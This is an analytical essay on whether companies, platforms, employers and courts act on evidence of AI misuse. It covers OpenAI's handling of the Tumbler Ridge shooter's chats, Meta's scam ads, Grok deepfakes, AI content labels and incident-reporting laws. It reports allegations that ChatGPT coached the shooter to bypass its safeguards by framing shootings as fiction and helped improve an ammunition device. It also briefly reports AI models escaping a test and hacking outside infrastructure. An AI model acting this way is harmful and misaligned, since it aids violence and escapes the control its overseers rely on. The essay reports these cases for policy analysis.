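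Reporting might even make attacks more likely, if people with violent thoughts stop talking about them to anyone who might persuade them to get help. There is some evidence of this from therapy. Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients raised homicide rates by about 5 per cent. Patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided patients who could create a legal problem. This is one statistical study, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways. A chatbot is also a poor substitute for a therapist. By OpenAI's count, its chatbot advised Van Rootselaar to seek help more than 500 times, and this did not prevent the attack.

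Privacy is a stronger objection to a law that makes companies search everyone's chats than to referring an account that staff have already read. OpenAI's software had flagged Van Rootselaar's chats and its staff had reviewed them, so she had already lost much of her privacy before anyone discussed the police. A referral would have been a further, serious intrusion, but on only one user. The company could have limited it by sending the police a name and a short explanation, and leaving them to get a warrant for the rest.

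A duty to report only what staff know would not directly require new monitoring, but it would give a company a reason to know less. A firm that never reviews violent chats would have nothing to report. Encryption or automatic deletion could also keep staff from learning about these chats, while giving users privacy they have good reason to want.

### What would a referral have added?

The police knew Van Rootselaar before the shooting and had once removed firearms. A sceptic could argue that a report about her chats would have made little difference, because officers with first-hand knowledge of her had not been able to prevent the attack. If the chats named no target or date, the police might have had no grounds for an arrest, and even a careful visit in June 2025 could have been forgotten by February.

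But neither OpenAI nor the police could see both the chats and the police file. Officers have more reason to check someone's house if they know that the person once had access to guns and has recently been describing gun violence than if they know only one of these facts. In the invented example, 72 of the 192 referrals after a flexible review are right, odds of 72 to 120. Suppose that an earlier removal of firearms is ten times as common among the attackers as among the harmless people referred. For anyone with that record, the odds rise to 720 to 120, a probability of about 86 per cent. The police may therefore have good reason to act on a referral that looks weak to the company, but the company can find this out only by making the referral.

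British Columbia's lawsuit contends that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". This claim is modest and probably true. To win damages, plaintiffs normally have to show that the deaths would probably not have happened if the company had acted, which is much harder to prove. A much lower chance of preventing deaths can justify calling the police. Suppose a flexible reviewer's referral has a 37.5 per cent chance of concerning a real attacker, police would stop one such attack in ten, and an attack kills eight people. Each referral would then save 0.3 lives on average, even though more than 96 per cent of referrals would prevent nothing. So OpenAI could have been wrong not to call the police even if the call would probably have failed.

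### Does OpenAI have a duty to warn?

Under American law, people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The best-known exception began with a murder in Berkeley in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a psychologist at the University of California that he was going to kill a woman readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her.

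In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The original case also suggests that calling the police may not be enough, since the psychologist did call them and Tarasoff still died.

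OpenAI denies that it has the same "special duty to warn" as a psychotherapist, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). There are good grounds for the distinction, since a therapist has professional training and meets the patient in person, while an AI company sees fragments of text from a huge number of people. If Van Rootselaar never named a victim, even a Californian therapist might not have been liable for failing to warn one.

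But therapists have this duty because they may be the only people who know about a threat, and the same can be true of an AI company. Staff whose job was to assess threats had reviewed this account, so the plaintiffs are not asking a court to hold OpenAI responsible for chats that nobody read. In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues both that it had no duty to warn and that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The second argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge.

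The families also have a claim that does not depend on any duty to warn. They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack through what ChatGPT told the shooter. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported in September that the chatbot had advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. In November it reported, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and suggested ways to improve it. If a court accepts that the product helped her, OpenAI would have to answer for its own conduct as well as for not reporting her. The company says the plaintiffs quote the chats selectively, and disputes that its updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to access.

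British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that OpenAI had turned down the province's request for the chats. Days before the province sued, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. It said the shooting raised questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, replied that the decision not to report had been made in the United States.

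OpenAI argued in a later motion that it had no duty to warn. Bot Mutiny dates the motion to 7 December, but *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says OpenAI had filed it weeks earlier and only the unredacted text came out that day. The court had apparently not ruled on either motion by then, so whether an AI company has a duty to warn remains undecided.

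In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chats quoted in the lawsuits under a blanket seal, and allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. The judge also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which limits what American companies may disclose about users' messages, applies to ChatGPT.

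The Act lets a company voluntarily give messages to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. If it covers chatbots, companies have a legal reason to hand over chats only when a threat is urgent. If it does not, they have more freedom to report a credible threat that is not yet urgent, and users have less protection than many of them probably think.

### What Canada has changed

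Canadian ministers reacted quickly to the shooting. The Logic, a business news site, reports that Solomon demanded details of the safety protocols of AI platforms operating in Canada, and that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to legislate if the answers were not good enough. OpenAI sent its letter after meeting with the ministers. Much less is public about what OpenAI's competitors have changed. Their rules matter too, because Van Rootselaar said the plan was to switch to another AI model.

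On 10 June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers large chatbots as well as social media. It would require each company to publish a safety plan that includes "the criteria and processes, if any" by which it decides whether to notify the police, but it would not require companies to report dangerous users. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), a guide from a Canadian law firm, adds that companies would have to disclose how often they notify the police. Geist (2026) had called for this kind of transparency as an alternative to mandatory reporting.

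Publishing the numbers would let outsiders compare companies and ask why one refers far fewer users than another. But the words "if any" mean that a company with no procedure for calling the police could apparently comply by saying it has none. The Digital Safety Commission, a new regulator, could fill part of this gap. It would have the power to issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers.

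If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure another person, the bill does require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where a person is immediately available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. Talking to a person may help more than a chatbot's advice to seek help. The rule protects privacy well and may help people who are frightened by their own thoughts, but it does little about users who close the chat and don't contact the service.

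British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill even though it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September, after the first Mother Jones report, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone would be accountable for what AI does, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A few days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) found it unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law.

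By 5 December a House of Commons committee had one day left of public testimony on the bill and was due to consider amendments in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes a debate mostly about the bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s and its definition of hate speech. DLA Piper expects that the bill may take years to come fully into force, even if Parliament passes it quickly, because the government still has to write most of the detailed regulations. Until then, each AI company operating in Canada can set its own threshold for calling the police and keep it private.

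## Do money and liability predict who acts? Platforms, employers and courts

If institutions ignore misuse because acting costs them, the ones that profit from misuse should act least and the ones it harms should act most. Social media companies sell advertising to scammers who use AI, while judges gain nothing from a brief full of invented cases. Employers fall in between, because AI can save a firm labour or embarrass it in front of a client. But platforms, employers and courts also differ in how easily they can prove misuse, so a better test is to follow one institution whose costs change while the evidence stays much the same.

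### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Scammers use AI to make famous people appear to recommend investments. The British consumer group Which? cites research by the firm Fenimore Harper on a campaign that used deepfakes of Keir Starmer, then prime minister. The advertisers spent more than £21,000 in one month on over 250 of these adverts on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram.

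In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertisers. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints that article and several later ones. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. Suspected advertisers below that threshold can keep advertising but must pay more to win an auction, an arrangement staff called a "penalty bid". Reuters gives no separate figure for scams made with AI.

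Meta's 95 per cent standard for banning advertisers makes sense as a way to minimise expected harm only if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer in place. If the software accurately rates 100 advertisers as 90 per cent likely to be frauds, Meta lets 90 scammers carry on to spare ten honest businesses.

The documents suggest why Meta set the bar so high. In late 2024 the company projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of revenue, about $135 million. That was about 4 per cent of the $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, such as those that falsely claim to represent a public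 figure. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion and noted that this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but would not provide a better one. He said the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, and that in tests, penalty bids had reduced scam reports and slightly lowered revenue. If so, the higher prices do some good, although Meta still takes money from advertisers it believes are probably criminals.

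Advertising revenue does not fully explain Meta's failure to act on reports of fraud. In 2023, staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent. Those scams were not advertisements, so Meta would have lost no advertising fees by acting on them. But it would have needed people to read the reports, and it was laying off staff at the time.

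Horwitz also tested the system by placing advertisements that promised a return of 10 per cent a week. Meta ran them and, through its AI tool, offered to improve them with generated pictures of people and the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

### What Meta did when inaction became expensive

Meta could reduce fraud by checking every advertiser's identity before accepting an advertisement, which would not require it to decide who is guilty. Its staff thought they could introduce these checks in any country in less than six weeks. They put the worldwide cost at about $2 billion, plus the loss of up to 4.8 per cent of revenue because some advertisers would fail or refuse the check. Meta decided to introduce the checks only where the law required them. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70 per cent of revenue already comes from advertisers Meta considers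 verified. Scammers can also use AI to forge the documents they submit.

Taiwan made advertiser verification compulsory, and its regulators told Meta that they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying, so Meta hurried to comply. Taiwan's government says that advertisements for investment scams then fell by 96 per cent and impersonation advertisements by 94 per cent. The government had also built its own AI system to scan advertisements, so verification probably does not explain the whole fall. Meta's tests in places with compulsory verification found an immediate fall of up to 29 per cent.

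Japan threatened to legislate but did not make verification compulsory. Its regulators were upset by scams that included AI-made celebrity endorsements, and they checked Meta's progress by searching its public library of advertisements. Meta's staff worked out which names and keywords the library's users searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. They wrote that they wanted such content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that this was not misleading, because deleting an advertisement from the library also removes it from the platform. But a regulator who judged the whole platform by those searches would have thought it had far fewer scams than it did.

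The difference between Meta's responses to the two governments is better evidence of its motive than the size of its scam revenue. Meta had the same technology in both cases and did as much as each government's pressure made worthwhile. Its staff also found that its system showed advertisements blocked in Taiwan to users in other countries instead, so some of the harm moved to those countries.

### Grok and the app stores

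The company that received evidence of misuse on X, Elon Musk's social network, had also supplied the tool. Grok is a chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, many users had it alter photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how users needed only a picture and a few words to do this. EPIC, an American privacy group, cites an estimate of three million sexual deepfakes in 11 days, about 23,000 of them depicting children.

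Users were making these requests in public posts, so X did not need a detector to learn of them. According to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026), X first limited non-paying users' ability to generate images in replies to posts. Paying subscribers kept that ability, and the tools were still available through Grok's own tab and app. A company worried mainly about the victims would hardly have based the limit on payment, although requiring payment may discourage some abusers and makes others easier to identify. xAI later limited the editing of pictures of real people and blocked image generation in some places. It says it "strictly prohibits" using its tools to undress real people.

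On 9 January 2026, three Democratic senators demanded that Apple and Google remove X and Grok from their app stores, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026). Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, appealed to the companies' interests as well as their rules. The senators wrote that ignoring X's behaviour "would undermine your claims in public and in court" that the stores are safer than downloading apps directly.

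The apps stayed in Apple's store, and to outsiders Apple looked as though it had done nothing. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes Apple's letter of 30 January to the senators. Apple wrote that it had found both apps in breach of its rules and had asked for a plan to moderate content. It rejected a first update because the changes "didn't go far enough", then decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not. It warned that it might remove Grok, then approved a later version. NBC News, which obtained the letter, found that users could still get round some of the restrictions.

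Apple acted against a famous app, but both stores were slower to act against obscure ones. In January, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) counted 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make sexualised images of women without their consent, despite both companies' rules. Apple then removed 24 and Google suspended several but would not say how many, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. In April, Campaign for Accountability found that the stores were still approving such apps and that their search suggestions and advertisements sometimes led users to them. Even searching for "nudify" brought up such apps, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven, IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms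 Despite Policy Bans* reports.

Apple and Google more likely left these apps in their stores because staff had little reason to search for them until a campaign group published a list than because of the money. A coalition that includes EPIC accuses the stores of "profiting from the deepfake abuse epidemic", and they may earn something from the apps, but a few dozen little-known ones can hardly matter to the income of companies that large. Grok was worth far more to its owner and probably to Apple, yet Apple confronted it within weeks because senators and the press were watching.

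Regulators have taken longer. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the Grok platform. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). The British regulator Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October. In December, as an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect, Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed more rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

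### Labels that platforms could have applied

Many AI tools attach a hidden marker to the images and videos they make, such as a line in the file's metadata or an invisible watermark. A platform that reads the marker can label the post automatically, with very little risk of wrongly accusing a photographer. Uncertain evidence is therefore a weak reason for failing to label these files.

In a 2025 audit, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos across five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own AI tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and said labelling was a work in progress.

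Indicator repeated the exercise in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test run on 21 September 2026 with 17 files from ten AI tools.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's second audit | Labelled in the September test |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
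| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

The September test covered more AI tools but far fewer posts, so Instagram may have improved less than the table suggests. Across all four platforms, 36 of the 59 uploads received a label. Two of the 17 files had no machine-readable marker. The platforms labelled 34 (65 per cent) of the 52 uploads that carried a marker.

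Platforms did worse with posts by ordinary users, who may have removed the marker. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 posts by eye, including some they had found by searching for sensitive subjects such as war and elections. Those sensitive posts included 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33 per cent) had a platform's label. The researchers counted only clear cases, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

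Platforms have a commercial reason to leave posts unlabelled, since some studies have found that people engage less with posts labelled as AI. But Instagram and X both rely largely on advertising, and their results differed widely. New European rules on marking AI content came into force in August 2026 and may have encouraged some companies to improve. Labels are also only one possible response, and in Instagram's reports to an EU database of moderation decisions, nearly all the decisions about synthetic media were to remove a post or show it to fewer people.

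*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, found that only a few platforms go further than a label when users fail to disclose AI content. It found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal when the platform mislabels human work as AI. A platform with no appeals has good reason to be cautious about using weaker evidence than a hidden marker.

### Why Deezer labels AI music

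The French music streaming service Deezer checks the tracks themselves for AI. It receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks every day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. By the end of 2026, it plans to let users exclude them from search results too.

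Much of the uploading of AI music serves a fraud, though uploading it is not in itself misuse. A streaming service typically shares a pool of money among musicians according to how often people play their tracks. A fraudster can upload thousands of AI tracks and have software play them. On Deezer, AI tracks receive 1 to 3 per cent of streams, but up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If the pool were €100 million, AI tracks received 2 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of these were fake, fraudsters would take €1.7 million that belongs to other musicians. Deezer (2026) excludes fraudulent streams when it calculates royalties.

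In this example the musicians lose the money, and Deezer pays out the same total either way. Deezer has less direct reasons to act. It depends on record companies for its catalogue, and in a survey it commissioned, 45 per cent of streaming users wanted to filter out AI music. It also sells its detection technology to other companies. Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry* describes a free scanner that checks playlists on rival services for AI tracks and comes with an invitation to move the whole library to Deezer.

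Deezer therefore fits the prediction that institutions act when they benefit financially, but its competitors fit it less well. Fake streams take money from musicians on every service that shares royalties this way, yet Deezer says it is still the only one that explicitly labels AI music. A small company may gain more from standing out than a market leader would. Even Deezer has not removed AI tracks or stopped paying for genuine plays of them, and it says such steps would need careful thought.

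### Employers and their clients

Consulting firms can profit from careless use of AI as long as the client doesn't notice. In 2025 Deloitte Australia charged the government about A$440,000 for a report on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The government published the report in July. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment, and the Australian Financial Review reported the errors in August. In October the government released a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

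Neither the firm nor its client had caught references that an outsider could check in minutes, and the firm gave the refund only after the press had reported the story. The following month, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador found false citations in a health workforce plan. The Canadian province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte Canada stood by the plan's conclusions and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations.

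Accounting firms have been stricter about their own staff. KPMG's Australian firm caught 28 people using AI to cheat in internal exams in the financial year that began in July 2025. One was a partner who had uploaded course material to an AI tool to answer questions in training about AI. The firm fined the partner A$10,000 and required them to retake the test. It found and acted on these cases before they became public in February 2026.

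KPMG earns nothing when its staff cheat in training, and it knows that tolerating cheating can be expensive. In 2021 the American audit regulator fined the same Australian firm $450,000 because more than 1,100 of its people had shared answers to internal tests. In 2022 EY, another large accounting firm, paid $100 million after staff cheated in ethics exams and the firm misled investigators. Neither case involved AI, but both gave accounting firms a reason to look for cheating before a regulator found it.

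There is more survey evidence on what employees do than on how employers respond. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57 per cent of employees who used AI said they had hidden it. Hiding AI use does not always break a rule, and a manager who is happy with the work has little reason to ask how the employee produced it. The firm can also benefit from an employee's secret use of AI, which is rarely true of a university and its students.

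Job applicants are easier for an employer to deal with. A firm that suspects an applicant of reading out a chatbot's answers in a video interview can hire somebody else, usually without a hearing or an explanation, so an honest applicant may never learn of the suspicion. Some employers have changed how they interview instead. In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would bring back at least one round of in-person interviews.

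### Invented cases in court

Courts began punishing the misuse of chatbots early. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing cases ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court. When the judge asked for copies, the two lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained more than 700 cases by the end of 2025. Outcomes include warnings, fines, orders to pay the other side's costs and referrals to the profession's regulator. Many of the people responsible had no lawyer, and judges often only warned them. Like Imperial College London's table, the database can't be used to calculate a true action rate, because a filing normally enters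 it only after a judge has mentioned the problem.

Some judges have concluded that small fines do not work. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations and referred them to the state bar. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. The court refused to make the lawyer pay the opponents' legal fees because the opponents had not noticed the fabrications. Lawyers who want to recover their fees therefore have a reason to check the other side's citations.

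Several things make courts readier to act than most institutions. A judge or clerk can look up a cited case in a legal database, and a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. The judge who reads the brief can also impose the penalty, without going through an administrator who might prefer to drop the matter. The court loses no customer by punishing a lawyer, and it suffers much of the harm if it misses a fake citation, because it may make a bad ruling that a higher court has to overturn. Each side also pays lawyers to find faults in the other's work, whereas a journal relies largely on volunteers.

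Even so, courts do not use all their powers. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London dealt with two cases together. In one, lawyers had cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It considered one barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to begin them.

Judges have been less open about their own mistakes. In July 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors such as false quotations. Both judges corrected the errors promptly, which most journals did not do. Wingate replaced his faulty order but at first declined to explain what had gone wrong. The public learned the cause only because Senator Charles Grassley questioned the judges, who said in October that junior staff had used AI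 to help draft the rulings.

### How well money explains the pattern

Money predicts some of this behaviour. Meta resisted checks that would have cost it revenue until Taiwan threatened larger losses, and X kept a dangerous feature for paying users longer than for others. KPMG had already been fined when it punished cheats. But journals earn little or nothing from a published paper with fake references, yet publishers had acted on fewer than 2 per cent of such papers in the Lancet audit. An institution can ignore misuse that brings it no profit if none of its staff are responsible for looking for it and no outsider can impose a financial penalty for neglect.

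Ease of proof may partly explain why courts do better. It cannot fully explain it, because hidden markers give platforms equally plain evidence and platforms still miss about a third of the marked files. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing how journals, consulting clients and courts respond to reports of invented references. On the present evidence, the likelihood of an outside challenge predicts action at least as well as profit does. Apple stood to lose more by removing Grok than by removing an obscure nudify app, but senators were asking about Grok.

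## What rules that rely on detection need in order to work

Many rules on AI work only if someone detects misuse and then acts on it. This is detection-based governance, as opposed to changing the task so that misuse gains nothing. The reasoning behind it goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people weigh the gain from an offence against the punishment they can expect. Becker used a single probability for being caught and convicted. For AI misuse it helps to split that probability in two:

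expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of action once detected × size of penalty

### Better detection or more action?

In the audit of biomedical journals, publishers had acted on 1.6 per cent of the papers with fake references. At that rate, a detector that catches half of all offenders gives each offender a 0.8 per cent chance of a penalty. A perfect detector would raise the chance only to 1.6 per cent. If the detector still caught half of all offenders but the institution acted on half of those cases, the chance would be 25 per cent. The penalty needed to deter a purely selfish offender would then fall from 125 times the gain to four times.

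The 1.6 per cent is only a rough guide to how institutions treat cases they know about, because publishers may never have heard about most of those papers, and many were only months old. If the action rate on known cases is 20 per cent, a perfect detector would raise the chance of a penalty from 10 to 20 per cent, while acting on half the known cases would be slightly better, raising it to 25 per cent.

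Better detection can also lower the action rate. Suppose there are 1,000 offenders and staff have time to pursue 20 cases a year. If the institution detects 500 offenders, it acts on 4 per cent of them. If it detects all 1,000, it acts on 2 per cent. Either way, each offender has a 2 per cent chance of a penalty. Better detection helps only if it also makes cases quicker to prove or lets staff pick out the worst ones.

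Punishing more students on weak evidence is not a solution, because deterrence depends on how much cheating raises a student's risk of punishment. If cheats have a 25 per cent chance of a penalty and honest students a 5 per cent chance, cheating adds only 20 percentage points to the risk.

Research on crime supports part of this reasoning. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. But he pointed out that almost all the evidence is about the chance of arrest, not what follows it. An arrest is unpleasant in itself, whereas a student or advertiser flagged by software may never find out, so a flag that leads to nothing probably deters much less.

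### Marks that platforms may ignore

The European Union's AI Act is meant to make AI content easier to detect. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that companies providing generative AI must put a machine-readable mark on its output. Organisations that use AI, which the Act calls deployers, must tell people when content is a deepfake, or when text on a matter of public interest was written by AI and not reviewed by a human.

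These duties began on 2 August 2026, but companies had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. They have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection methods work together, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, a guide by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The duties apply because an AI made the content, so nobody has to suspect misuse first. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for failing to mark AI content as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower figure applies.

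A social network that only hosts a post is usually neither the provider nor the deployer under the EU AI Act. It can read the marks that the Act requires in AI-generated content, but it doesn't have to show users a label. The Digital Services Act, a separate law, lists labels among the measures that the largest platforms may take to reduce risks. People who make deepfakes for non-professional purposes have no duty to label them either. Platforms labelled only about two-thirds of the marked files in a September test, so better marking alone may not achieve much. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the rules can make institutions more accountable but cannot by themselves deal with the wider threats to European democracies.

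The EU's new ban on "nudify" tools comes closer to a duty to act. Since 2 December, a company may not supply an AI system that foreseeably produces intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. The Act, as reprinted by Jarovsky, requires those safeguards to prevent such images and "correct observed or reported misuse". A company that does not act on reports therefore has a weaker defence, and the fine can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

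### Reporting incidents to a regulator

Incident reporting laws require AI companies to tell a public authority when something has gone badly wrong. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had such laws for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own. These laws mostly concern dangerous failures of the AI itself, but some incidents they cover could begin with a user's misuse.

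| Law | In force | Who must report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | The model's provider, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly from December 2027 | The system's provider, to national authorities | 2 to 15 days | Set by national law |
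| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The model's developer, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due January 2027 | Large developers, to a new state office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

The trigger in the EU is a "serious incident". The definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers AI that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. The firm says industry has criticised many of these terms as vague. The deadlines depend on the type of harm. The voluntary Code of Practice for AI companies allows two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most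 other harm.

The duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or monitors exams for cheating, does not yet apply to much. An amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) postponed the rules that define these systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but may not have to report future ones. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes a second case, known as RubyGems. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of it and was in touch with OpenAI, but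 that the company had filed no formal report. According to Euractiv, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

The Code has gaps too. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code sets no deadline for the kind of event OpenAI confirmed in September, which involved a German wiki. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. These cases show that a vague trigger can leave both the company and the regulator unsure whether anyone has broken the law, though they don't show how the companies would treat evidence about a dangerous user.

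The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can also charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for every day a breach continues, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act. At the full rate, these payments would exceed a fine of 3 per cent of yearly turnover after 219 days. Daily payments are a better remedy for delay than a single fine, which stays the same however long the company delays.

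SB 53 has a much higher trigger. A "critical safety incident" includes loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if either causes death or injury. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is roughly a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general can seek fines only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's final version borrows much of California's framework.

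Even if all of these laws had been in force in June 2025, none would have required OpenAI to report Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. Nobody had been hurt yet, so there was no serious incident under the EU's rules, and a shooting that kills eight people is far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. The decision would still have depended on OpenAI's own referral threshold, which the company has since loosened.

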